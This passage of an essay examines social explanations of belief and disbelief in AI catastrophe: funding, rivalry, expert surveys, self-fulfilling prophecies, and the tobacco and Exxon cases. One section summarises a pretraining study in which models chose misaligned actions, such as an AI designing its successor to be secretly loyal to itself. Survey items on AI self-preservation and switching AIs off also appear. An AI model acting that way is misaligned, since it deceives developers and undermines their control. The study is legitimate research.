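| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this; Google, for example, publicly apologised for present faults in its image generator |
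| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on fake content and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not a fixed sum and concern about one risk can lead people to care about others. They accept that talk of extinction may distract people to some extent, but find the argument largely unsupported.

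Their evidence ends in 2024, before the loudest warnings, but more recent events suggest the same conclusion. In November 2026, less than two months after the companies called for a slowdown, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). People might have cared even more about data centres if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the warnings clearly did not make them forget the issue.

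Risto Uuk, the reconstruction's second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. His affiliation is a reason to check the evidence, most of which is public, rather than rely on the summary.

Even if warnings about AI distract people from present problems, the danger could still be real. News of an approaching asteroid could be true and still distract a town from its potholes. The distraction argument can also serve a company that prefers to discuss present problems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current issues with AI deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions.

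### Money against regulation

The people with the most to lose from strict AI rules have a financial reason to think the danger is small. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

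A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it does not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge. The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

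Stan cites a count that AI groups spent $79 million on congressional races in this election cycle, and Campaign Legal Center finds that the industry gave more than $180 million to such groups and related nonprofits. Both totals combine the two camps, so we can't tell from either how much money supports disbelief in AI risk.

A donation against regulation does not show that the donor disbelieves the warnings either. Brockman helps run a company that has warned of catastrophe. A donor might fear AI and still think that fifty different state laws would do more harm than good. Donations do show that some people have a strong interest in light regulation, and their reassurances deserve the same suspicion as a company's warnings.

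A 2014 meeting gives more direct evidence of a motive. Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, with support from Yann LeCun and other researchers at Facebook. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world with AI. This motive explains why he wanted Musk to be quiet, but it doesn't explain why he later called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, because he might have thought so even if he hadn't owned a company.

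### Reputation and rivalry

AI researchers have also suffered from big promises. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which the AI Now Institute describes as a universally acknowledged failure. Funding for AI fell after such disappointments, and for years many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Anyone who remembers this has a professional reason to play down dramatic claims about AI, whether hopeful or frightening. They would have that reason even if the latest claim were true, so it is not truth-sensitive.

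If memories of past disappointments were a major cause of disbelief today, older researchers should be more dismissive than younger ones in the same specialism. No study cited here makes that comparison. Hinton lived through the disappointments and became worried anyway. Younger skeptics can't be reacting to disappointments they don't remember, though their teachers may have passed on the habit of skepticism.

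Researchers also compete for grants and for the attention of journalists and officials, so those who study extinction gain if it seems urgent, and those who study biased algorithms or surveillance gain if it seems far-fetched. Gebru, who heads an institute that works on present harms, has called the narrative of existential risk a diversion. Her position gives her a motive to say this, but also knowledge of those harms, and she may have chosen her work because she already thought them more important.

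A similar rivalry exists over methods. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Researchers who work on other approaches would like this to be true, while companies that have spent billions on scaling would like it to be false. The respondents were also judging the systems available at the time, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

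### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Some experts may be unconcerned because they have never studied the case for concern. Field (2025) set out to test this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants said how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings for four of these statements.

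| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These averages also offer a rough test of the commercial explanation. People in industry were a little more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but they had slightly less confidence in the off switch. Commercial interest does not seem to have divided the two groups much. But judging from the decimals, the averages come from only about fourteen people in industry and seven safety researchers.

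Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. That correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared), though Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15%, which is only three or four people, thought that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

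The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work and chose that work partly because they were worried, so a few of them could account for much of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence implies.

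Field also ran an experiment, which avoids the problem of direction. He randomly assigned participants to read either one of three short warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Those who continued then rated the statements again. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish that the warnings had any effect. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of disbelief, we might expect a larger shift, though participants read for only five minutes.

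His data would support the opposite explanation about as well. The most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could say that they fear AI because they don't understand how it works. The evidence is thin for both this claim and the claim that skeptics just haven't read enough, so both call for the same caution. Ignorance does matter where it is established. An expert's opinion about whether an AI would resist correction is little evidence if the expert has never considered why it might, and the same is true of a frightened philosopher's opinion about what current training methods can achieve.

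### Andreessen's explanation of fear

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen offers two social explanations of the warnings. The first is self-interest. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal alcohol. Andreessen thinks that some AI executives are like the bootleggers, since regulation would protect them from competitors, and that professional safety researchers earn their living from alarm. The second explanation is that our culture has taught us to fear our own inventions, through stories such as the myth of Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

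Old stories about dangerous technology may explain why the public is receptive to warnings about AI, which is a reason to give public alarm less weight. But Hinton and LeCun both grew up with these stories, so the stories can't explain why they disagree. The same culture also has hopeful stories about technology, which might incline an investor to expect abundance.

People have exaggerated the dangers of many past technologies, so some initial doubt about a new warning is sensible. They have also underestimated the dangers of some, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. How dangerous each technology was depended on facts about that technology, and we cannot learn from asbestos or early railways whether people could correct a very capable AI.

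Andreessen also makes a first-order argument. He says that AI is mathematics and code, and that it has no motive to kill because it did not evolve in a struggle for survival as animals did. This argument deserves an answer regardless of his investments, and the argument from instrumental convergence is one. But readers who rely on his word alone should discount it because of his investments in AI, just as he discounts the word of safety researchers because of their salaries.

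### Speaking against one's interest

Applying the same test to both sides may still mean discounting one person's claims more than another's, and claims deserve more weight when the people making them lose something by speaking.

Swoboda and colleagues recount that Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for means to slow the industry that pays them, and many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Their employers' calls for a slower pace are harder to judge. A coordinated slowdown would also bind competitors and might preserve the leaders' advantage, so we can't tell how much the companies calling for it would lose until there are actual rules.

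Some skeptics have also spoken against their interest. Thorstad published his case against rapid self-improvement while he worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which relied on donors sympathetic to effective altruism. A safety researcher who reported that an alarming result disappeared in a better experiment would similarly be speaking against their interest.

A person usually has several interests, though. An employee who signs a warning may lose money but gain her friends' admiration, and a philosopher who criticises his donors' beliefs may impress other philosophers. Personal sacrifice is also better evidence of sincerity than of knowledge. Hinton clearly means what he says, but both he and Thorstad could be sincerely wrong.

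In the earlier example, a woman raised her estimate of the chance that an AI system would escape control from 10% to 47% after a warning from someone who lost money by giving it. Suppose an equally well-informed person then independently told her that the system was safe, and lost just as much by doing so. If this statement had the same likelihood ratio in the other direction, she should return to 10%. To move from there, she would have to ask what each of them knew about the system.

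## Beliefs about AI that help make themselves true or false

Beliefs about AI can change what happens with it. Investors who expect a powerful system may pay for the computers it needs, and engineers who expect it to be dangerous may build in safeguards. A sociologist who studies these beliefs is therefore studying some of the causes of the outcome, and her findings are first-order evidence about it. This use of her findings relies on a belief's effects rather than its origins, so it does not commit the genetic fallacy.

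### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined depositors at a sound bank in 1932 who hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their savings, which makes it insolvent. He defined a *self-fulfilling prophecy* as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it come true. A *self-defeating* prediction, which he called a "suicidal prophecy", changes people's behaviour so that what it predicts doesn't happen. Neither occurs in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

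Merton warned that the prophet will point to the outcome as proof that he was right all along. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) proposes asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. For bank failures, Merton's own example, the answer is often no. Economic historians studying American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed were already in worse shape than those that survived. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed them. Large depositors, who knew more about banks' finances, left their money in the sound ones.

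### An equation that changed its market

Donald MacKenzie, who had traced Pearson's statistics to his eugenics, later studied a theory that changed what it described. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that the formula fitted New York prices only roughly, and at first fitted prices on Chicago's new options exchange even less well. By the late 1970s the differences between the formula's prices and Chicago's were too small to matter.

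This was partly because traders were using the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices. They sold the options that the sheets showed to be overpriced and bought the underpriced ones, which pushed prices towards the formula's. The formula also assumed that traders could borrow all the money they needed, which American rules did not allow. Regulators then let dealers hedge entirely with borrowed money if they held roughly the amount of stock given by the theory.

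Sociologists call this effect *performativity*. In the strong sense, which MacKenzie named after Barry Barnes of the Edinburgh school, using a theory makes the world more like the theory's description of it. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, notes that such a theory can still be true. He also objects to the name, which comes from the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, whereas publishing a formula changes nothing until people act on it. Likewise, a chief executive's forecast of AGI can affect the outcome only through what investors, engineers and officials do next.

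MacKenzie answers the objection that traders had simply learned the correct prices by pointing out that the formula's fit worsened again after the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Under the formula's assumptions, a fall that large had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. So traders could not keep the formula accurate just by using it, though this doesn't settle how much their use had improved the fit before the crash.

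Using a model can even make it less accurate. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* distinguishes this effect from ordinary failure. A likely example is portfolio insurance, a technique based on the same theory, in which investors sold as prices fell. Many sold on the day of the crash and probably deepened it.

### From expectation to capability

The promise of AGI could be self-fulfilling in a similar way. Barkett, drawing on the sociology of expectations, notes that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make success more likely. Companies spend the money on chips and researchers and build better systems, which strengthen the expectation and attract more money.

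This gives a forecaster a legitimate reason to ask why investors believe in AGI. Suppose she thinks AI will reach very high capability by 2040 with probability 0.8 if they keep their faith and 0.4 if they lose it. If she is 90% sure they will keep it, her forecast should be 0.76. If she then learns that most of them are only copying one another, and decides their faith has just an even chance of lasting, her forecast should fall to 0.6. The social origin of the belief gives her a reason to think it less likely to be true, but only because the belief affects the outcome.

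Disbelief in AI can also be self-fulfilling. When funders lost interest after the disappointments of the 1980s, researchers had less money for work that might have proved the funders wrong.

### Moore's law

The best-studied precedent comes from the computer chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. His prediction became known as Moore's law, and many people regard it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

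Mollick (2006) shows that Moore's law looks more accurate than it was because people kept changing it. Moore lengthened the doubling time to about two years in 1975, and journalists later wrote of 18 months. Memory chips actually doubled in density about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and people attached Moore's name to that rate afterwards. Belief in the law can't explain its early successes either. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had planned their business around the 1975 forecast.

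Later, companies had to keep to the pace. In the race to make 64K memory chips, most American firms tried to get ahead by using methods meant for the next generation, and ran into delays. Before foreign competition, their delays would have held up the whole industry, but this time Japanese firms improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took it over. But this pressure came from rivals and could have set a fast pace even if nobody had heard of Moore's law.

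Belief probably mattered more for coordination. Intel could not make denser chips unless other companies developed the materials and machines, and a supplier has little reason to develop a machine unless it expects chipmakers to be ready for it. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps for what companies should have ready and when. Van Gerven recalls in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore later said the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

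This differs slightly from Merton's kind of prophecy. Biggs would also require that at least some of the people involved don't realise their own belief is producing the result. The engineers who wrote the roadmaps knew they were setting a target. Those who plan data centres years ahead for AI systems that don't yet exist may be doing much the same.

### Where nature sets limits

Moore's revised forecast of 1975 also included a prediction that failed. He knew that companies were developing memory from charge-coupled devices, which could pack components almost as tightly as was practical, and he expected doubling to slow only after these chips arrived, around 1980. But natural background radiation disturbed the chips, the product failed, and the slowdown began almost at once. Although the industry's confidence could lead it to fund the research, that confidence had no effect on how sensitive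 the chips were to radiation.

People also expect limits that turn out not to exist. Chipmakers thought that photolithography, the use of light to etch circuits, would stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on alternatives. Engineers kept improving photolithography, and it remained in use decades later.

In an extreme case, the belief has no factual basis. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days from trading postal coupons. He never tried to carry out the trade and paid early investors with the money of later ones. Biggs reports that the sums invested quadrupled every month until the scheme collapsed. The investors' belief produced the returns for a while, but it could never have made the coupon trade profitable.

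Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, reports that MacKenzie rejects the "crude claim" that sufficiently authoritative people could have made any option formula work. Healy adds that a theory can shape a market more easily than a physical system, because a market consists of what people do. AI is somewhere in between, because its share prices depend on opinion but whether a larger model can solve a given problem does not. More money has produced better systems partly because larger models perform better, and if that stopped being true, enthusiasm alone could not make up for it. A failed expectation of AGI would therefore look like the charge-coupled devices, with spending still rising while results stopped improving on tests that persuasion cannot affect.

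### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can prompt precautions that later make it seem unfounded. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases found in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Scientists have good reason to trust the general result, because they can study the chemistry in a laboratory and had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica before the treaty.

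The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Skeptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also escaped serious problems. But those countries may have depended less on vulnerable computers, and they benefited from software that others had repaired. Some of the danger was certainly real. A computer in Sheffield that nobody had fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong risk estimates for Down's syndrome. Nobody knows whether leaving most systems alone until they failed would have caused a disaster or only a brief disruption.

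When people have taken precautions, the absence of a disaster is by itself weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose precautions would reduce a real danger to a 5% chance of disaster in a given year. A year without disaster would then have a probability of 0.95 if the danger was real and 1 if it was imaginary, so someone who gave even odds that it was real should lower her probability only to about 49%. If AI causes no catastrophe after years of safety work, believers and skeptics will both say they expected this, and they will need evidence about what the safety work prevented.

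MIRI warns that there will be a catastrophe unless governments act. If they do act, the absence of a catastrophe can't refute a conditional warning like this. Such a warning is also convenient for someone who is wrong, because they can credit their own vigilance for every year without a catastrophe.

### Warnings that speed a race

Merton also described how a belief that war is inevitable can help cause one. Each country arms itself and treats the other's defensive preparations as a threat. Warnings about AI could similarly persuade people to build it sooner. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

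Altman knew why he had helped to found OpenAI, but he was also needling a critic. It is also unclear whether the warnings brought large language models forward by years or hardly at all. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 while working on machine translation, and somebody would probably have built large ones without any warning.

The effect of warnings about AI risk probably depends on which parts people accept. An official who believes that AI will be extremely powerful, but not that people may fail to correct it, has a reason to speed up its development. One who accepts both claims has a reason to slow it down, unless she thinks a rival will go ahead anyway. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers could use private documents from the time to compare what officials and founders heard with what they then did. If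 the warnings did speed up a dangerous race, they would have made themselves more likely to come true, but this would not show that the danger was already as great when people first gave them.

### Training AI on text about AI

Beliefs about AI can also affect outcomes more directly, because language models learn from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, makes models behave worse. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly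 or well in risky situations.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The first set of scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the second came from textbooks. The researchers had written artificial documents about situations like those in the first set, but none for the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

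| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped, but the filter took out neutral discussion and fictional villains as well as safety warnings, so the experiment can't show which of these did the harm. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, which did not extend to the textbook questions. Random guessing would also select the misaligned action half the time, so 51% is little evidence of a preference for it. The examples of AI behaving well made by far the largest difference, and many of them described an AI that considers misbehaving and decides against it. Writers can apparently discuss the danger without making it worse, as long as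 the AI in the story makes the right choice.

The effects partly survived a simple version of the further training that companies give models before release. When the researchers then prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained with the good examples. But the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, they found lasting harm.

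These models are small and far less capable than the best ones, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers also trained each version only once, because of the cost, so they don't know how much two identical runs would differ by chance.

A critic might still conclude that people who warn about AI are creating the danger and should keep quiet. This is a legitimate use of a social fact as first-order evidence, but the critic would have to show whether the warnings make models better or worse. In this experiment, the same documents made a model slightly worse at one stage of training and better at the next. The critic would also have to weigh any harm against the precautions that the warnings prompt, which no experiment on training data can measure.

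## Arguments from social origin in the tobacco and climate controversies

People who suspect AI companies of distorting the debate about AI's dangers often compare them with cigarette makers. Tobacco is the best-known case in which the origin of a claim was good evidence against it. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking causes cancer, and their own papers later showed that they knew it did. Opponents of climate regulation tried a similar argument against climate scientists, but it failed.

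### The tobacco strategy

In 1950, researchers published the first solid evidence that smoking damages health, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (Camargo 2026). In December 1953, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. The companies agreed that none of them would advertise its brand as less likely to cause "you-know-what", according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit 2009). A company with a safer cigarette would normally want to say so, and smokers could have learned from rivals' attacks on each other's products.

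On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said that cigarettes were not injurious to health and that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer, and they called for more research. They kept to this position for more than forty years. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, the head of the public relations firm, had convinced them to support science rather than shun it. The companies set up a research committee and paid for studies that might reassure smokers.

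The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999, and the trial court admitted almost 14,000 exhibits. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a later brief in the case, quotes many of their internal documents. The companies had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. British American Tobacco wrote that one of the industry's international committees was for "throwing up a smoke screen". A senior Philip Morris executive explained that the strategy gave smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing to smoke. The brief is one side's summary, but it follows the trial judge's findings of fact, which the companies did not challenge on appeal.

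An honest scientist could have called for more research in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Kessler (2006) found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. But the tobacco companies would have called for more research whatever the evidence was, and they kept doing so for thirty years after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 had settled the question. Their denials therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should have left a smoker's opinion unchanged. Their internal admissions should have changed it, because a cigarette company's chemist has nothing to gain by finding carcinogens.

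The evidence that smoking kills did not depend on these documents. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published study of them to 1995, long after scientists had answered the best objections on their merits. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker and a paid consultant to the industry, suggested that some gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with an arithmetical argument. Suppose smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the gene explains the whole difference. If only people with the gene ever got the disease, the gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If other people sometimes got it too, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common. Nobody knew of such a gene.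 This reply holds whether or not the industry paid Fisher.

### Who paid for the reviews

A lawsuit can reveal what some executives knew, but finding out whether industry money was associated with particular conclusions across a whole literature requires counting articles by funding and conclusion. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles on passive smoking published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors rated the articles' quality without knowing who had written them or what the study was meant to test.

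Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of these (74%). When Barnes and Bero controlled for article quality, peer review status, topic and year, only a tie to the industry was still associated with the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of unaffiliated authors had found passive smoking harmless, their odds would have been 1 to 9, and an odds ratio of 88.4 would mean that about 91% of affiliated authors found the same. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, which in this example corresponds to between 65% and 98% of affiliated authors, but even the low end is far above 10%. The pattern also lasted. Tobacco in Australia, a reference work, cites a 2017 review of papers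 in one toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% had conclusions favourable to the industry and none had unfavourable ones.

Barnes and Bero did not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry could have hired people who already doubted the danger. The difference hardly matters to a reader who counts opinions, since hiring doubters and changing minds would both produce many reassuring reviews whether or not passive smoking was harmful. More importantly, a review's quality did not predict its conclusion, so a reader could not have identified the industry's reviews by looking for sloppy work. *The Science for Profit Model* describes one way this can happen, in which a company pays for sound research on questions whose answers are bound to be safe for it.

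Barnes and Bero's odds ratio doesn't show that passive smoking is harmful either. They could have found the same figure if the industry had been right and the unaffiliated authors had all been prejudiced against smoking. Settling whether passive smoking is harmful required studies of smoke and disease.

*Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) treated the tobacco industry's use of a study separately from the strength of the study's evidence. *The Times* had reported "no significant danger" from a study that it said involved over 12,000 people, and a body funded by the tobacco industry quickly made use of the report. But the study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. It put the risk for people married to smokers at about 1.1 times the normal risk, with confidence limits of 0.5 and 2.4, so it could neither demonstrate an effect nor rule out a large one.

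P. N. Lee, who co-wrote the study, was a consultant to the tobacco industry. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, later criticised him for not mentioning this in a book that argued passive smoking is harmless. Yet when Lee and his co-authors pooled all the published studies in 1986, they found an increase in risk of about 30%. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, noted that this was consistent with their own estimate of 20% to 50%. Lee's paper mentioned only biases that would exaggerate the effect, so readers were right to be wary of his interpretation. But readers who dismissed everything he wrote because of his clients would have missed a figure that supported his opponents.

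There is now much more evidence. In *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many studies, and found that passive smoking significantly raises the risk of eleven diseases or health problems and has no significant association with eight others. Knowing who paid whom could not have shown which conditions belonged in which group.

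The internal documents are also less damning about passive smoking than about smoking. A writer for Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the documents don't show executives privately conceding that other people's smoke causes lung cancer or heart disease. They do show that the industry attacked a 1981 study for a statistical error even though its own consultants said there was no such error. That was dishonest even if the executives had no firm opinion about the danger.

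### Exxon's own projections

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the tobacco strategy through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, and found some of the same people involved. The physicist Frederick Seitz, for example, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later co-founded an institute that cast doubt on global warming. Oreskes and Conway thought that he and his colleagues acted mainly from a political fear that regulation was a step towards socialism.

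The involvement of the same people in both controversies is suggestive, but a company's own research is better evidence. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperatures. Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed.

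They also calculated a *skill score* for each projection, which compares its errors with those of someone who had predicted no change in temperature. A perfect projection scores 100%, and a score of 67% means roughly that the typical error was a third as large as if one had predicted no change. The company's scientists did about as well as everybody else:

| | Exxon and ExxonMobil | Academic and government scientists |
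|---|---|---|
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04 °C | 0.19 ± 0.03 °C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty of the projections | ±21% | ±16% |

The company said something different in public. A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

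The charge of deception rests on what Exxon's scientists were telling its executives at the time, not on the accuracy figures, because nobody at Exxon could know in 1982 that the projections would turn out right. Those scientists never suggested that human activity would not warm the planet. The company did not hide all its research, since five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers.

Readers can apply the same suspicion to the people who exposed Exxon. Supran and colleagues received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Supran and Oreskes have also advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their oil shares. They disclose this activism in the paper. Their activism is a reason to check whether they left out any projections that proved inaccurate. Others can do this because the documents are in public archives and the temperature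 records are public.

### The attack on climate scientists

Opponents of climate regulation also said that climate scientists exaggerate because alarm brings in grants, and that they lean to the left. The grant incentive is real, but Exxon's scientists worked for an employer with the opposite interest and projected almost exactly the same warming as academics did. If grants had produced the academics' figure, an oil company's researchers should have projected less warming. The comparison is imperfect because Exxon's scientists developed most of their models with academic co-authors. They seem to have made one projection on their own, in 1982, and its skill score was 82%.

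In November 2009 somebody published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which kept one of the main records of global temperature. The emails gave the critics the private documents they had lacked. In a 1999 email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many people took this to mean that temperatures were falling and that he had covered it up.

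The decline was in tree-ring data. Scientists use the density of old tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. In some northern forests, ring density stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960 and wrongly implied cooling. In a graph for the cover of a report, Jones replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings without marking the join. An independent review led by Muir Russell in 2010 called the graph misleading and criticised the scientists for not being open enough with their data, but it did not doubt their honesty or rigour. The reviewers also downloaded public weather-station data, wrote their own program and produced a similar temperature record in less than two days.

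The physicist Richard Muller, who had been a critic of Jones, assembled a team to recalculate the record from scratch, partly with money from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, an industrialist with large oil interests. In 2011 the team reported warming that closely matched the earlier records.

Both sides' private documents contained embarrassing things, but only the tobacco and oil companies' papers contradicted what the companies were telling the public about the main question. The climate scientists complained about their critics and made one bad graph, but they believed in private, as they said in public, that the world was warming. Satellites, ocean measurements and Muller's team would still have shown the warming even if those scientists had all been frauds.

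When a speaker's private documents contradict his public statements, they show that his word is unreliable, but only independent evidence can show whether the statements were true. Exposing the tobacco companies' dishonesty did not by itself establish that smoking causes cancer. This is easy to forget because the documents and the independent evidence both counted against the companies.

### Latour's worry

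Bruno Latour had spent much of his career showing the human work that goes into making a scientific fact. In a 2004 essay, he asked whether this kind of criticism had "run out of steam". In Camargo's summary, Latour lamented that people with an interest in sabotaging sound science were using tools that scholars had made to protect society from ideology posing as science. One of his examples was a Republican strategist who advised politicians to keep stressing "the lack of scientific certainty" about global warming. Latour admitted that he too had tried to show a lack of certainty in science.

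He was conceding that explaining how people made a fact can easily sound like arguing that it is false, and that scholars like him had not guarded against this. He did not concede that his earlier studies were wrong, or that facts come about without human work. He said he had always aimed to get closer to facts. He also did not show that the deniers had learned anything from scholars, and the cigarette companies had settled on their strategy in 1953, about twenty years before his field existed.

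Camargo thinks the more basic problem is that sociologists of science assume scientists are trying to find things out, however biased they may be, which makes the sociologists' methods unsuited to studying people who distort science on purpose. This seems too pessimistic about the symmetry principle. An investigator who asked the cigarette companies and their critics the same questions, such as what they believed in private and what they did with unwelcome results, would have found a large difference. But anyone who agrees with Latour and Woolgar that "interests" are something people attribute to each other would find this difference harder to describe.

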